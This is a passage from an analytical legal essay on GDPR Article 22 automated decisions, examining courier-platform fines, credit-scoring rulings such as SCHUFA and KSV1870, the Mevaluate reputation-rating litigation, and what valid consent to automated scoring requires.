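Garante Privacy next fined the delivery company Deliveroo €2.5 million, in its *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* (2021), dated 22 July. The legal news site JD Supra reported that Deliveroo had not been transparent enough about the algorithms that assigned orders and booked shifts, and that it too had to start checking the algorithms' results periodically. A court in Bologna had already ruled in December 2020 that Deliveroo's booking system was discriminatory, the first such ruling by an Italian judge, according to Nardocci (2021).

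### After the first fine

Foodinho challenged its fine, and a Milan court annulled the 2021 order in April 2022. The order was still annulled when inspectors returned that December, which may explain why Foodinho had not done more to comply, but its duty to offer human review came from the GDPR and did not depend on the order. Italy's highest court, the Corte di Cassazione, overturned the Milan judgment in September 2023. Foodinho then failed to resume the case before the competent court, and the order became final.

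The inspectors returned because Sebastian Galassi, a Glovo courier, was killed in a road accident while making a delivery in Florence in October 2022. Afterwards his account received a message saying that Glovo had deactivated it because he had not complied with the terms and conditions. An employee had in fact disabled the account by hand to stop anyone else from using it, and the software had then sent its standard message. Foodinho blamed human error, but Garante Privacy disagreed because the system sent that message automatically whenever an account changed status, whatever the reason.

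The standard message also undermined the nearest thing Foodinho had to a review. Under its deactivation procedure, Foodinho suspended the account and emailed the courier a description of the suspected breach. The courier had six days to reply, and the operations team considered any reply before restoring or closing the account. But the courier also received the standard message, which presented the deactivation as final and mentioned no way to reverse it.

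Couriers had even less recourse against their scores. Customer ratings were only one of the score's four components. Couriers could send the support team a "general" objection to their ratings, but they could not see which customer or order a rating came from. Foodinho gave the authority no information on how it handled these objections or what their outcomes were.

Foodinho relied on an expert report to show that humans were involved. The report recorded 198 manual changes across Italy in one week, which the authority considered far too few for a system with thousands of couriers. These changes also corrected scores and slots, while the software still calculated the scores.

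For deactivations, the experts had searched only for records that contained an operator's email address, so they could not have found any carried out by software alone. They had also inferred from a modest workload that staff had time to examine each case. But the authority's figures showed nearly 40% more deactivations per day than the experts had assumed, and staff also had to handle the blocks.

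The authority found that for some types of deactivation Foodinho had claimed to carry out a "manual check" but gave no evidence that the check influenced the outcome. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had faulted Uber on much the same grounds.

Human involvement did not always help couriers. Foodinho's records showed that operators had disconnected couriers for "reassignments", meaning that the couriers had refused or handed back orders. Italian law forbids platforms from excluding couriers for turning down work, and Foodinho said it never did so. Staff at outside call centres also deactivated accounts, and Foodinho could not show that it had given them instructions for doing so.

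The authority concluded that Foodinho had again breached Article 22(3) in its scoring, order assignment, account blocks and some deactivations, and that the breach was continuing. More than three years after the authority's first order, couriers still had no adequate way to get a human to review those decisions.

The second fine was €5 million, nearly twice the first. The number of couriers had nearly doubled too, and 36,545 had made at least one delivery since January 2022. Both fines come to a little under €140 per courier, although the first count includes everyone registered and the second only those who had worked. The authority also banned Foodinho from using facial recognition to verify couriers' identities, QuotidianoPiù (2024) reported. Foodinho must also prevent discriminatory uses of customer ratings and comply with Italian rules on remote monitoring of workers, according to Eurofound's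 *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024).

### What the exemption changed

In the second case Foodinho again argued that the scoring was necessary for its contracts, and concluded that it could not have breached Article 22. Garante Privacy replied that this was irrelevant, because it had accused Foodinho of omitting the safeguards that come with the contract exemption, not of lacking a legal basis for automated decisions. Later in the decision it wrote that the exemption applied because couriers worked under a contract for services performed through the platform.

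Any platform could say the same of its workers. If a contract for platform work is enough to qualify for the exemption, the word "necessary" restricts nothing, and a company can automate any decision it likes as long as it offers a review afterwards. The authority did not need to settle this because Foodinho was in breach either way, but it twice allowed an exemption that Foodinho might well have failed to justify.

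The contract exemption clearly applied to Foodinho, but the company did not provide the human review that the exemption requires. The exemption does not explain this failure, because Foodinho had told couriers that it made no automated decisions and cited the contract only as a fallback after the authority accused it. A company that had relied on the exemption from the start would have known that it owed couriers a review.

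The exemption had more effect on the remedy. If the authority had rejected it, Foodinho would have had to abandon the scoring or have a human examine each decision in advance. With the exemption, Foodinho could keep ranking couriers and only had to add the safeguards. A courier who keeps missing the Saturday evening slots would probably have benefited more from an end to the ranking than from the right to complain about it.

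### Could people do it by hand?

The best argument for the exemption is that no delivery company could assign thousands of shifts and orders by hand. Foodinho never fully developed this argument. In 2021 it described its platform as software that assigned deliveries faster than a person could, but that dispute was about the couriers' employment status. In the later case, it justified sending standard messages by pointing out that it had signed up 120,857 couriers since 2016. The authority answered that even standard messages must fit the situation and tell couriers how to get a block or deactivation reversed.

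The argument is convincing for individual orders, since a meal would go cold while a dispatcher compared the positions of fifty couriers. It is much weaker for shifts, because booking opened only twice a week and software can fill shifts without scoring anyone. In 2019 Foodinho was already using this less intrusive method regularly for the places it left open to all couriers.

Missed shifts made up only 5% of Foodinho's score in Florence, so the aim of discouraging couriers from booking shifts and not turning up, which deprives others of the work, would justify little of the score. In November 2023 a court in Palermo ruled that three of the four components (orders delivered, high-demand hours and missed shifts) were discriminatory. The three made up 67% of the Florence score, and it is hard to see how a contract could make them necessary.

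The number of couriers does not excuse the lack of review on request either. There were 6,369 deactivations in 2022, or about 17 a day, few enough for a small team to examine each one before it took effect. There were about 148 blocks a day. If one blocked courier in ten had asked for a review and each review had taken 15 minutes (both figures are invented), one employee could have done each day's reviews in about four hours.

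A reviewer can check whether the data are right, even if the grounds for a decision leave nothing else to decide. Foodinho deactivated couriers for using bots when, for example, an account booked shifts on two different days in less than a second. The authority thought such grounds left no real room for human judgement. But the data can be wrong, as in 2022, when Foodinho had to suspend its facial recognition checks because a bug closed the app and the system recorded a failed identity check. This could block couriers who had done nothing wrong.

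## Credit scores and refused applications

Banks, phone companies and energy suppliers often give customers credit, and many of them let software refuse anyone whose credit score is too poor. Their claim to the contract exemption is more direct than a delivery platform's, because the decision determines whether there will be a contract at all. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority accepted this claim from an energy supplier and, unlike its Italian counterpart in the Foodinho cases, used figures to explain why. In the same decision it ruled against the company that had calculated the score. It could do so because the EU's Court of Justice had held in 2023 that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision.

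### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells lenders and other businesses how likely people are to pay their debts. It assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics, assumes they will behave as the others did, and expresses the forecast as a score. In the case before the Court, SCHUFA had passed on negative information about a woman, called OQ in the judgment, and a lender had then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

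OQ complained to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice (CJEU) whether SCHUFA's calculation fell within Article 22. The CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that it did, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

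The Court considered the three parts of the scope test. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the consumer's score is insufficient. Such a score therefore affects the applicant significantly, even though the bank makes the refusal.

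The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, because it had decided nothing. The bank could not give her one either, because a bank generally doesn't know how the score was calculated.

This changes the practical meaning of an example in the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, in which a loan officer makes a decision based on a profile compiled by software. The officer's decision is still outside Article 22, but if the officer nearly always follows the profile, the company that compiled it has now made an automated decision itself.

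The outcome depends on that condition. Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders use the scores. In the next case, a scoring firm can therefore argue that its clients make their own decisions, and the applicant cannot see the clients' files to prove otherwise. One German regional court ruling, LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), addresses this difficulty by presuming that a client that pays for scores relies on them, unless there is evidence to the contrary. LG Bamberg's *Immaterieller Schadensersatzanspruch infolge der Mitteilung eines automatisiert berechneten Bonitätsscores* (2025) likewise treats passing on a score as a serious interference when the score is an essential criterion for lenders, and allows the person to seek an injunction. Not every German judge agrees. According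 to the headnote of Gesetze Bayern's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisierte Scorewertbildung ohne Außenwirkung* (2025), Article 22 gives nobody a right to stop a firm from calculating a score or sending it to others.

### A decision-maker without a contract

Once a credit score counts as a decision, the scoring firm needs an exemption for it. The contract exemption is a poor fit because OQ wanted a contract with a lender and had none with SCHUFA. The English text of Article 22(2)(a) refers to a contract between the person and "a data controller", which leaves a little room to argue that SCHUFA's score was necessary for the lender's contract. The German text uses "the controller", which leaves much less room for that argument.

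Credit scoring could also be exempt if a law authorised it. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the paragraph on scoring in Germany's federal data protection act was sufficient authorisation, because it regulates the use of scores and not their calculation. The Court of Justice then said that an authorising law must require controllers to use sound statistical methods, limit errors and prevent discrimination. The law must also give people at least the rights that Article 22(3) attaches to the contract and consent exemptions, including the right to human intervention.

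That last requirement goes beyond the article's wording. The Court reads the article as requiring a government that authorises automated decisions to provide human review on request. Before the ruling, legal authorisation had seemed to be the exemption that could leave a person with no review at all.

A scoring firm that has no contract with the people it scores and no adequate statute to rely on can use only the explicit consent exemption. This consent is awkward to collect because those people have usually never dealt with the firm.

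### Refused within a minute

In the Austrian case, a man had hired an intermediary to arrange his electricity and gas contracts. At 13:25 on 17 October 2023, the intermediary started an online application to the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. The supplier's system sent a welcome message at 13:29 and a refusal at 13:30, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*. The system had queried the credit agency KSV1870, which returned a "RiskIndicator" of 403, meaning a 3.53% chance of payment default within 12 months.

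A later letter from the supplier suggests that its system refused everyone with a score of 400 or more. After the man complained, KSV1870 checked his score by hand and reduced it to 337, which corresponds to a 1.98% chance of default. The supplier would apparently have accepted him as a customer with the corrected score.

It took him five months to get that correction, partly because neither company accepted that the decision was its own. The refusal referred him to KSV1870 for any questions, but according to KSV1870's privacy notice, the business partner alone made the assessment. The privacy organisation noyb, which represented him, wrote in *Unsere Wasserkraft & KSV 1870* that the companies seemed to be passing responsibility for an individual review back and forth. KSV1870's contracts also required its clients to guarantee that they complied with data protection law and to indemnify KSV1870,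 according to heise online's *Schufa ruling sets a precedent*.

The Datenschutzbehörde (2025), the Austrian authority, readily found that the scope test was met. Nobody can check documents, query a database, decide and write a refusal within one minute, so the decision was automated. The supplier argued that the effect was not significant because the man had found another energy contract. But that contract was on worse terms, and the authority observed that energy for the home is a basic need. Cancelling a contract a minute after it was formed could also count as a legal effect.

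So the supplier needed an exemption, and it relied on the one for decisions necessary for a contract. It received between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month. The authority started from the premise that a sensible business checks whether customers can pay before it supplies them. It considered prepayment as an alternative, but thought the supplier would become less competitive if new customers first had to prove themselves that way.

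The authority then calculated how much work checking by hand would take. At 30 minutes per application, which it called a deliberately low estimate, 6,000 applications a month would take 3,000 hours, or about 18 full-time employees. It found this economically neither feasible nor reasonable to expect. It concluded that automation was necessary because the supplier had no other realistic way to decide whether to enter into the contract. It also held that such decisions inherently disadvantage some people, and that this did not rule out the exemption.

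KSV1870 could not use the same argument because it had no contract with the man and had never intended to make one. He had not consented either, and the Austrian trade regulations it cited did not authorise automated decisions. The authority held that KSV1870 had broken the ban, and prohibited it from scoring him for automated decisions without his consent.

Oddly, the supplier may lawfully refuse applicants automatically on the basis of a score that the agency may not lawfully produce for this purpose. If other authorities follow the decision, a lender that wins on the contract exemption will still need a source of scores, and the scoring firm will need either consent or clients whose staff really weigh the score against other facts. The prohibition itself covers only one man's data. In its announcement, noyb (2025) celebrated the ruling against KSV1870 and mentioned that the supplier had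 failed to inform him, but left out that the supplier had won on Article 22. The decision was not yet final, and noyb expected the companies to appeal.

The contract exemption allowed the supplier to refuse applicants without the human examination it would otherwise have owed them, which is the effect critics describe. Applicants could still request a review afterwards. The supplier reconsidered the man's case after he complained, but it did not offer him a contract until 10 January 2024, twelve weeks after the refusal. The terms were less favourable, and he had already signed with a competitor.

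The authority found no breach of Article 22(3) because the applicant had been able to put his case and had received an offer, and it was not the supplier's fault that he no longer needed it. He had argued that a right he could use only after a refusal came too late. The authority replied that nobody would want a human to reconsider a favourable decision, so the right can apply only after a refusal. This is a fair reading of Article 22(3), but it doesn't explain why twelve weeks was acceptable for something the authority itself had called a basic need.

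### The solar firm

In May 2026, a Berlin court applied the word "necessary" much more strictly in a case about a company that leases solar panels or sells them in instalments over 20 to 25 years. Customers talked to an adviser, then signed an application for a site visit. The company checked their credit with SCHUFA before sending a technician to inspect the roof. One man signed on 23 April 2024 and heard a month later that he could not get a contract because of his SCHUFA score. He complained, and the Berlin data protection authority issued the company a formal warning, which it challenged.

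Article 22 did not decide this case. PPC Land's *Solar firm loses GDPR fight over Schufa checks run before site visits* reports that an internal review department considered the applicant's score along with a partner's score, home ownership and technical feasibility. The company relied on Article 6(1)(b) of the GDPR, a general rule that permits the use of personal data when necessary for a contract or for steps the person requests before one.

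The court accepted most of the company's account of its business. It agreed that a seller financing a customer for up to 25 years has a legitimate interest in checking creditworthiness, and it found it understandable that the company wanted to do so before paying for a technician's trip. It also said the authority could not insist that the company charge for the visits, because offering them free was a business decision.

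The company still lost. Under the Court of Justice's case law, data processing is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable. The company used to run the check after the visit, so it could hardly claim that running it earlier was indispensable. The check also didn't count as a step that the man had requested, because the company's privacy notice said it would come later, after he had received a preliminary plan for his panels. The company might have been able to rely on its legitimate interests instead, but it hadn't properly told him what they were.

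The Austrian authority and the Berlin court both declined to redesign a company's business, but only the Austrian authority let the business model determine what was necessary. Under the Berlin court's standard, a bank whose loan officers used to examine every application would struggle to show that it cannot make loans without automated refusals. The comparison is limited because the court was considering when a company may check someone's credit, not whether a human must take part. Still, both provisions require necessity for a contract, and the Working Party's test for Article 22 (no other effective and less intrusive means) is closer to the Berlin court's approach than to the Austrian authority's estimate of staff costs.

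### Two fines over credit cards

Two German authorities have fined financial companies over automated refusals of credit cards. In May 2023 the Berlin authority fined a bank €300,000 after software rejected a customer's application and the bank would not give him comprehensible reasons, according to the authority's press release (BlnBDI, 2024). GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines, lists the bank as Deutsche Kreditbank. In September 2025 the Hamburg authority announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company whose software had refused several customers despite their good credit (HmbBfDI, *Zwischenbilanz 2025*, 2025).

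The Berlin authority seems to have assumed that an exemption allowed the bank to automate the refusal. The database lists breaches of the GDPR's transparency principle, the right of access and Article 22(3), but not of Article 22(2), which contains the exemptions. Article 22(3) can be breached only if one of those exemptions applies.

The German authority fined the bank for not explaining its decision to the customer, and its published criticism was about the missing reasons rather than the lack of human intervention. The bank owed the customer an explanation because no human had made the decision. Moldova's National Centre for Personal Data Protection explained in *German Federal Data Protection Authority imposes 300 000 euro fine against bank* that the GDPR attaches special transparency duties to decisions made without human intervention.

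The Hamburg case is less certain. GDPR Enforcement Tracker notes that no human took part in the decisions but lists the articles breached as unknown. The authority described the offence as a violation of customers' rights in automated decisions and cited a lack of transparency in its headline. This suggests that, as in Berlin, the authority let the automated refusals stand and fined the company for a lack of transparency. It does not show whether the authority examined the exemption and accepted it, or did not need to consider it.

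The Austrian ban enforced the SCHUFA ruling, as datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* says. The blog post also presents the Hamburg fine as enforcement of the ruling, but that fine concerned a company's own refusals, which Article 22 already covered. Berlin had fined a bank for something very similar six months before the ruling.

If the Hamburg customers really had good credit, an employee with their files and the authority to approve a card could have corrected the refusals fairly easily. But customers need to know what to object to before they can get that far. Fining secrecy can therefore help creditworthy people whom software turns away, though it may seem a timid response.

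### What the applicant needs to know

The Court of Justice addressed this in a dispute over a mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator refused a customer, known as CK, because the result of an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria was unfavourable. The contract would have cost her €10 a month, and her credit score was in fact good, according to Recent developments in European Consumer Law (2025). She asked Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency gave her limited information, citing business secrets, so the Austrian authority ordered it to give her more, according to Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025).

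The dispute went through the Austrian courts to the Court of Justice, which ruled on 27 February 2025. The Datenschutzbehörde summarised the judgment when it decided the KSV1870 case later that year, saying that people have a right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism worked and why it produced the result in their case. The purposes of the explanation include letting people check whether their data are correct and use their rights under Article 22(3) effectively.

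The Court also indicated that an explanation could be sufficient if it tells the person how far different data would have changed the result. A complex formula is not enough, because hardly anyone could understand it, and neither is a detailed description of every step in the calculation. In an invented example, an applicant who learns that she would have been approved without one unpaid bill from 2021 knows what to look up and can send the reviewer the receipt.

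KSV1870's explanation shows how little an agency might tell people about their scores. It listed the variables in its RiskIndicator and told the man that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The authority pointed out that no other effect is conceivable. It was also unimpressed by the explanation that payment problems lower a person's creditworthiness and property raises it. The authority ordered KSV1870 to disclose which of his data it had used, on what statistical principles, and how each item influenced the score, in terms an average person could follow.

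The authority wrote that such superficial information left him unable to put his point of view effectively. If the same reasoning applies to the supplier, the finding that it had respected Article 22(3) looks doubtful. Unsere Wasserkraft's privacy notice did not mention automated decisions. When the man asked, the supplier never explained the logic, and it denied to the end that Article 22 applied. The authority found that the supplier had breached its duties to inform him, but still accepted its review as adequate.

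This is harder to defend because the supplier made its offer in January 2024, before KSV1870 corrected the score in March. Whoever reconsidered the application presumably saw a score of 403 with no explanation, and the man could not supply one. A better-informed reviewer might have found the mistake and given him the contract he had originally applied for.

OQ has had to wait even longer for an explanation, which she would have needed within days to rescue her loan application. In late 2025, seven years after her complaint, the administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled that SCHUFA's information was inadequate. According to a summary by IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce, the court found that abstract or general statements were not enough and that SCHUFA had to describe how it had arrived at her individual profile. The Hessian authority must now take action against SCHUFA, though it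 may choose how.

### Is an instant refusal necessary?

Lenders can make a respectable case for the exemption. Credit checks for small contracts have to be cheap. A phone company that earns €10 a month from a customer would lose a good part of the first few months' income if an employee spent half an hour on the application. The checks also have to be fast, because someone who wants to buy shoes on invoice will go to another seller rather than wait until Monday for an answer.

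Most refusals may also be right. In a 2024 study, banks and online sellers estimated that about 6% of credit refusals were unjustified, as reported in the institut für finanzdienstleistungen's *Zu viel Standardisierung führt zu ungerechtfertigter Verweigerung von Krediten* (2024). If that is accurate, an employee who spends 30 minutes on each refusal works for more than eight hours to find one mistake, and all customers bear the cost. (Those who make the refusals also made the estimate, so the true share could well be higher.)

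These are good reasons to use software, but they do not show that refusing applicants without human involvement is "necessary", a test that the European Commission has since proposed to rewrite. The Austrian authority compared full automation with only one alternative, in which employees examine all 6,000 applications. A supplier could instead let software accept everyone with a good score and have employees review only the applications that the software would otherwise refuse. The authority observed that nobody asks for a review of a favourable decision.

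The difference in cost is large. Suppose, for illustration, that one application in ten has too poor a score, since the decision gives no actual figure.

Employees would then examine 600 applications a month. At the authority's figure of 30 minutes each, that would take 300 hours, or fewer than two full-time employees instead of 18. Even if the software rejected three applicants in ten, the supplier would need only five or six people. A company with tens of thousands of new applicants a year might find that burdensome, but it would be much harder to call it "economically unreasonable".

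The authority rejected prepayment because a supplier that demanded money in advance from all new customers would become less competitive. It did not consider whether a supplier could offer prepayment only to people with poor scores, who would otherwise be refused. Phone companies already sell prepaid contracts, so the operator in CK's case could have offered her one while it looked into her score.

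A lender could object that an employee who sees only a score of 403 and a limit of 400 will confirm the refusal every time. The review would then be nominal, and under the SCHUFA ruling the score would still be the real decision. The objection is sound if the employee has nothing else to go on. A meaningful review would require information the software lacked, such as a payslip or an applicant's explanation of an old debt. Collecting it takes time, so the review would probably take more than 30 minutes, although there are far fewer cases than the authority assumed.

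The argument from speed is strongest where a refusal does the least harm. If a website refuses a shopper credit for a pair of shoes, the shopper can usually pay by card. PPC Land notes that in cases involving the online retailer Zalando, regulators accepted credit checks only once the shopper had actively chosen to pay by invoice. An immediate answer is useful at that point, and a refusal may not be significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

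A refusal matters much more for a bank loan, a household's electricity or a solar installation financed over 25 years, and the decision can wait a day. Unsere Wasserkraft could have accepted good applicants at once and told the others that an employee would look at their applications. The man it welcomed at 13:29 would have lost very little if an employee had asked KSV1870 to check his score and then written to him the following afternoon.

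## Consent to being scored

For a credit agency like KSV1870, explicit consent is the only exemption left. A dispute over a reputation-rating service called Mevaluate shows how hard it is to say what valid consent to a score requires. The Italian data protection authority banned the service in 2016, and Mevaluate won in court in 2023. But the courts applied Italy's pre-GDPR privacy code, and they never settled the most serious objection, that many of the people rated would have had no real choice.

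### A rating from A to Z

Mevaluate planned a web platform that would rate the reputations of people and companies, so that employers, clients and suppliers could check whom they were dealing with. Members would upload documents such as criminal record certificates, tax certificates, diplomas and court judgments. "Reputation consultants" would check that the documents were genuine, and an algorithm would turn them into a rating. *Rating reputazionale e diritto alla spiegazione* (Galli, 2023) describes a person's rating as three letters, for criminal, tax and civil records, followed by two numbers, one for education and one for work and civic engagement. The best rating is A-A-A-100-100 and the worst is Z-Z-Z-0-0.

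Joining was voluntary, but the platform would also have affected people who were not members. A member could also create a profile "against" somebody else. Members who were employers or clients were supposed to include a contract clause in which workers, contractors and customers authorised the platform to publish documents about them. Anyone who refused would not get the contract, and anyone who later withdrew the authorisation would lose the contract.

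Garante Privacy's *Piattaforma web per l'elaborazione di profili reputazionali* (2016) banned the whole scheme while Mevaluate was apparently still building the platform. It held that workers and customers who agreed under such a clause did not consent freely, because they were under threat of losing the contract. Nor did people who joined only to counter a bad profile that someone else had made.

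Garante Privacy also objected that no law regulated this kind of rating, that Mevaluate had not shown that its algorithm worked, and that the people rated could not contest the result. It doubted whether an automated system should be trusted to assess something as hard to measure as a reputation.

### Seven years in court

In 2018 a court in Rome lifted most of the ban, keeping it only for profiles of people who had not joined. The court reasoned that private parties are free to organise systems for vouching for one another, that the members had consented, and that the market would expose a poor formula.

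Italy's highest court, the Corte di Cassazione (2021), overturned that judgment. It held that the market might determine whether a rating was any good, but not whether a member's consent was valid. In the court's view, people who join a platform do not accept an automated assessment by joining if they cannot know the algorithm's "executive scheme" and the elements it takes into account. The court also put the burden of proving valid consent on the controller.

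It did not define "executive scheme", and the rest of the litigation was about the phrase's meaning. When the case returned to Rome in June 2022, the lower court found that members could learn from Mevaluate's rules which facts counted for more or less than others, but not how the system arrived at a result. The court wanted the weight of each factor and an account of how the factors interacted. Galli notes, for example, that recent events counted for more than old ones, but the rules did not specify whether the system measured age in days, months or years. Galli also notes that failures to meet civil obligations counted according to their "gravity", which the rules did not define.

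In October 2023 the highest court, the Corte di Cassazione, reversed the Rome court again. According to the court's digest, *Rassegna mensile ottobre 2023 settore civile* (2023), consent is valid if it covers a definite system of parameters. Mevaluate did not have to disclose the weight of each component or the mathematics that combined them, and members did not have to understand the mathematics. This time the court decided the case itself. It recognised the consent as lawful and annulled the authority's decision, according to Rapisarda's *Autodeterminazione informativa e trattamento algoritmico dei dati personali* (2023).

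Part of the highest court's reasoning is rather odd. The Rome court had asked for the "specific weight" of each factor, and the highest court objected that this is a scientific term for the ratio of a material's weight to its volume, as quoted in QuotidianoPiù (2023). Galli replies, fairly, that the phrase was apt because the system multiplies facts by numerical weights.

The weights can change what a member is agreeing to. In an invented example based on Galli's, a violent offence has a starting value of 10 and a weight of 5, while an offence against public decency has a starting value of 5 and a weight of 10. Multiplying value by weight gives 50 for each. Someone who had read only that both kinds of offence count, and that violence is more serious, would not expect them to damage a rating equally.

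The highest court was right that hardly anyone needs the formula. But it also said that applicants must be able to know the procedure, described in detail and without ambiguity, and Galli thinks Mevaluate should have lost by that standard. Di Martino (2024), in *Il consenso trasparente (e non solo informato) nell'età degli algoritmi*, reads the ruling more strictly, as saying that people who know only the output, and not the logic that leads to it, have not validly consented. This reading fits some of the court's language but is harder to reconcile with the outcome, since the court accepted the consent of members who knew the factors but not the weights.

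Neither ruling dealt with whether people could refuse. In 2021 the authority's lawyers had also attacked the contract clauses and the penalties for members who withdrew permission to publish. The public prosecutor recommended allowing the appeal on the penalties. The Corte di Cassazione had already decided the case on transparency and did not go on to these points. In 2023 it left them aside again, which Galli criticises because information and freedom are separate requirements. (He notes that the platform's current rules no longer seem to contain the clause for workers and customers.)

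### The same rating under the GDPR

Galli also asks what would have happened if the GDPR had applied. The reputation consultants compare members' entries with their documents but do not correct the calculation, so they would probably not count as meaningful human involvement. When he wrote, it was unsettled whether a rating that somebody else acts on is a "decision". In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case that it is if the recipient draws strongly on it.

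Mevaluate would then have needed an exemption. Galli thinks it could have used the one for contracts, because members ask for the rating and the association agrees to produce it. But Mevaluate's 2016 plans ruled out contesting a rating, and under the GDPR neither a contract nor consent could have made that lawful.

The GDPR probably also requires a fuller explanation than the 2023 ruling did. The Austrian authority ordered KSV1870 to tell a man how each item of data had influenced his score, whereas Mevaluate could keep its weights secret. The comparison isn't exact, because the Austrian order concerned an explanation after the scoring and the Italian ruling concerned what people must know before they agree to it. Brutti (2024), in *Mito del consenso e rating reputazionale*, points out that a right to an explanation is not always an effective remedy. Even a perfect understanding of the rating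 doesn't make a contractor freer to refuse it if refusing means losing the job.

### What valid consent requires

Under the GDPR, consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and people must be able to withdraw it. Consent to an automated decision must also be explicit, which means the person must state it expressly, for example by signing a form or ticking a separate box next to a sentence that names the automated decision. Each condition raises different problems for loan applicants, job applicants and platform workers.

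**Specific.** A bank can meet this condition fairly easily, because it is asking about one decision. "I agree that software alone will decide this application" would do, and a general acceptance of the bank's terms would not. A job applicant who lets an employer store her CV has not agreed that software may reject her, still less that it may do so for every vacancy over the next two years. Consent from a platform worker is the hardest to make specific, since the decisions continue for as long as he works and the company can change the rules. When Foodinho rewrote its scoring formula, a courier's agreement to the old one would not have covered the new one. (A standing permission for an AI agent to decide whatever comes up has the same weakness.)

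For consent to be **informed**, the loan applicant has to know that no human will look at her application before she gets an answer, roughly what the software considers, and what a refusal would mean for her. The bank can tell her this in a short paragraph if it knows how its credit agency calculates the score. An employer that has bought its ranking software also needs to know how it works, because it cannot get informed consent to something it does not understand. Foodinho could not have relied on its couriers' consent, because its privacy notice told them that it made no automated decisions.

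Consent must be freely given, which means people must be able to refuse without suffering for it. In its guidelines on consent (2020), the European Data Protection Board considered it problematic for employers to rely on the consent of current or future employees, because they are unlikely to feel free to refuse. Most job applicants are in that position, and a platform worker who already depends on the income has even more to lose. A loan applicant is somewhat freer, at least if she needs the money for a holiday rather than for rent.

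Consent must be withdrawable, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it, but withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. This condition therefore does little for someone who faces a single decision. The loan applicant may have only a few seconds to withdraw before the software decides, and after a refusal she needs a review. The job applicant may have a few weeks. The right could be valuable to the platform worker, because he could stop future scoring. The company would then have to give him shifts in some other way, and if it closed his account instead, he would not really be able to withdraw.

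### When there is no other way to apply

If a bank only takes automated applications, an applicant who wants a loan but objects to being scored by software must either accept the scoring or go without the loan.

Under Article 7(4) of the GDPR, anyone assessing whether consent is freely given must take "utmost account" of whether a company makes a contract conditional on consent to processing that the contract does not need. Recital 43 goes further and presumes that such consent is not free. If the bank needs an automated decision for the loan contract, it can use the contract exemption without relying on consent. If it doesn't need one, it may not normally make consent a condition of the loan, so explicit consent is useful only where the bank also offers another way to apply.

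In the same guidelines, the European Data Protection Board rejects the kind of argument a bank might make, that consent is free because the applicant can go elsewhere. The freedom of her consent would then depend on what other companies offer. Often she also has no real alternative. If most lenders in a country buy scores from the same agency and refuse applicants automatically, she can apply to ten of them and get the same refusal each time.

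Mevaluate's clause was an extreme case of this problem. A builder who wanted a contract would have had to let the platform publish documents about him, though building work doesn't require a reputation score. The authority recognized this in 2016, and nothing in the later judgments contradicts it.

### Has anyone won on consent?

Nobody is known to have won under Article 22 in the Dutch, Italian, Austrian and German disputes over platform work and credit, and no company in those cases is known to have argued explicit consent as its main defence. KSV1870 had no consent to rely on, and the Berlin authority did not publish which exemption, if any, it accepted for the refused credit card. Mevaluate's victory comes closest to a success, but the court decided that case under older law.

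The small number of cases could mean that companies seldom use consent or that people seldom challenge it. Companies have good reasons to avoid relying on consent. They must prove that each person gave it and be ready for people to withdraw it, and consent from a worker or job applicant may be invalid however carefully they word the form. The contract exemption avoids these problems, and regulators have accepted it from Foodinho and an Austrian energy supplier.

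People may also not complain because they got the loan, or because they ticked a box and assume that they signed their rights away. Many of the disputes that reach court are about access to information, where consent is no defence, as in the Uber and Ola cases. Mattassoglio, in *Artificial Intelligence and Credit Scoring*, expects disputes between scoring companies and the people they score to become more common, which may produce some rulings on consent.

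The first explanation is probably the better one for cases that companies have defended, because a bank with ten thousand signed consents would surely mention them. That reasoning applies much less to ordinary practice, where a form may have asked for consent for years without anyone testing it. Regulators could find out whether such forms are in use by collecting application forms from a sample of lenders, employers and platforms. The answer would matter beyond the EU, since South Korea's law also has a consent exception.

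### What a click shows

Companies that rely on consent usually collect it on a screen that people accept without reading. In the best-known experiment, *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The students could skip the privacy policy with a "quick join" button, and 74% did. Those who opened the policy spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though reading it at a normal speed would have taken about half an hour. Everyone saw the terms of service, which would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them.

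The terms said that NameDrop could share users' data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and that users would pay by handing over their first-born child. About 93% agreed to the terms, and 98% missed these clauses.

People with money at stake don't read contracts much either, though a mortgage applicant may well read more carefully than students who had little at stake in signing up for a free website. For *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand software shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part.

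Both studies are strong evidence against consent that a company buries in its terms, which would not be explicit anyway. They are weaker evidence against consent given by ticking a separate box beside a single sentence. Most people could read "software alone will decide" in the time that the students spent on NameDrop's policies, but neither study tested whether they would think about it.

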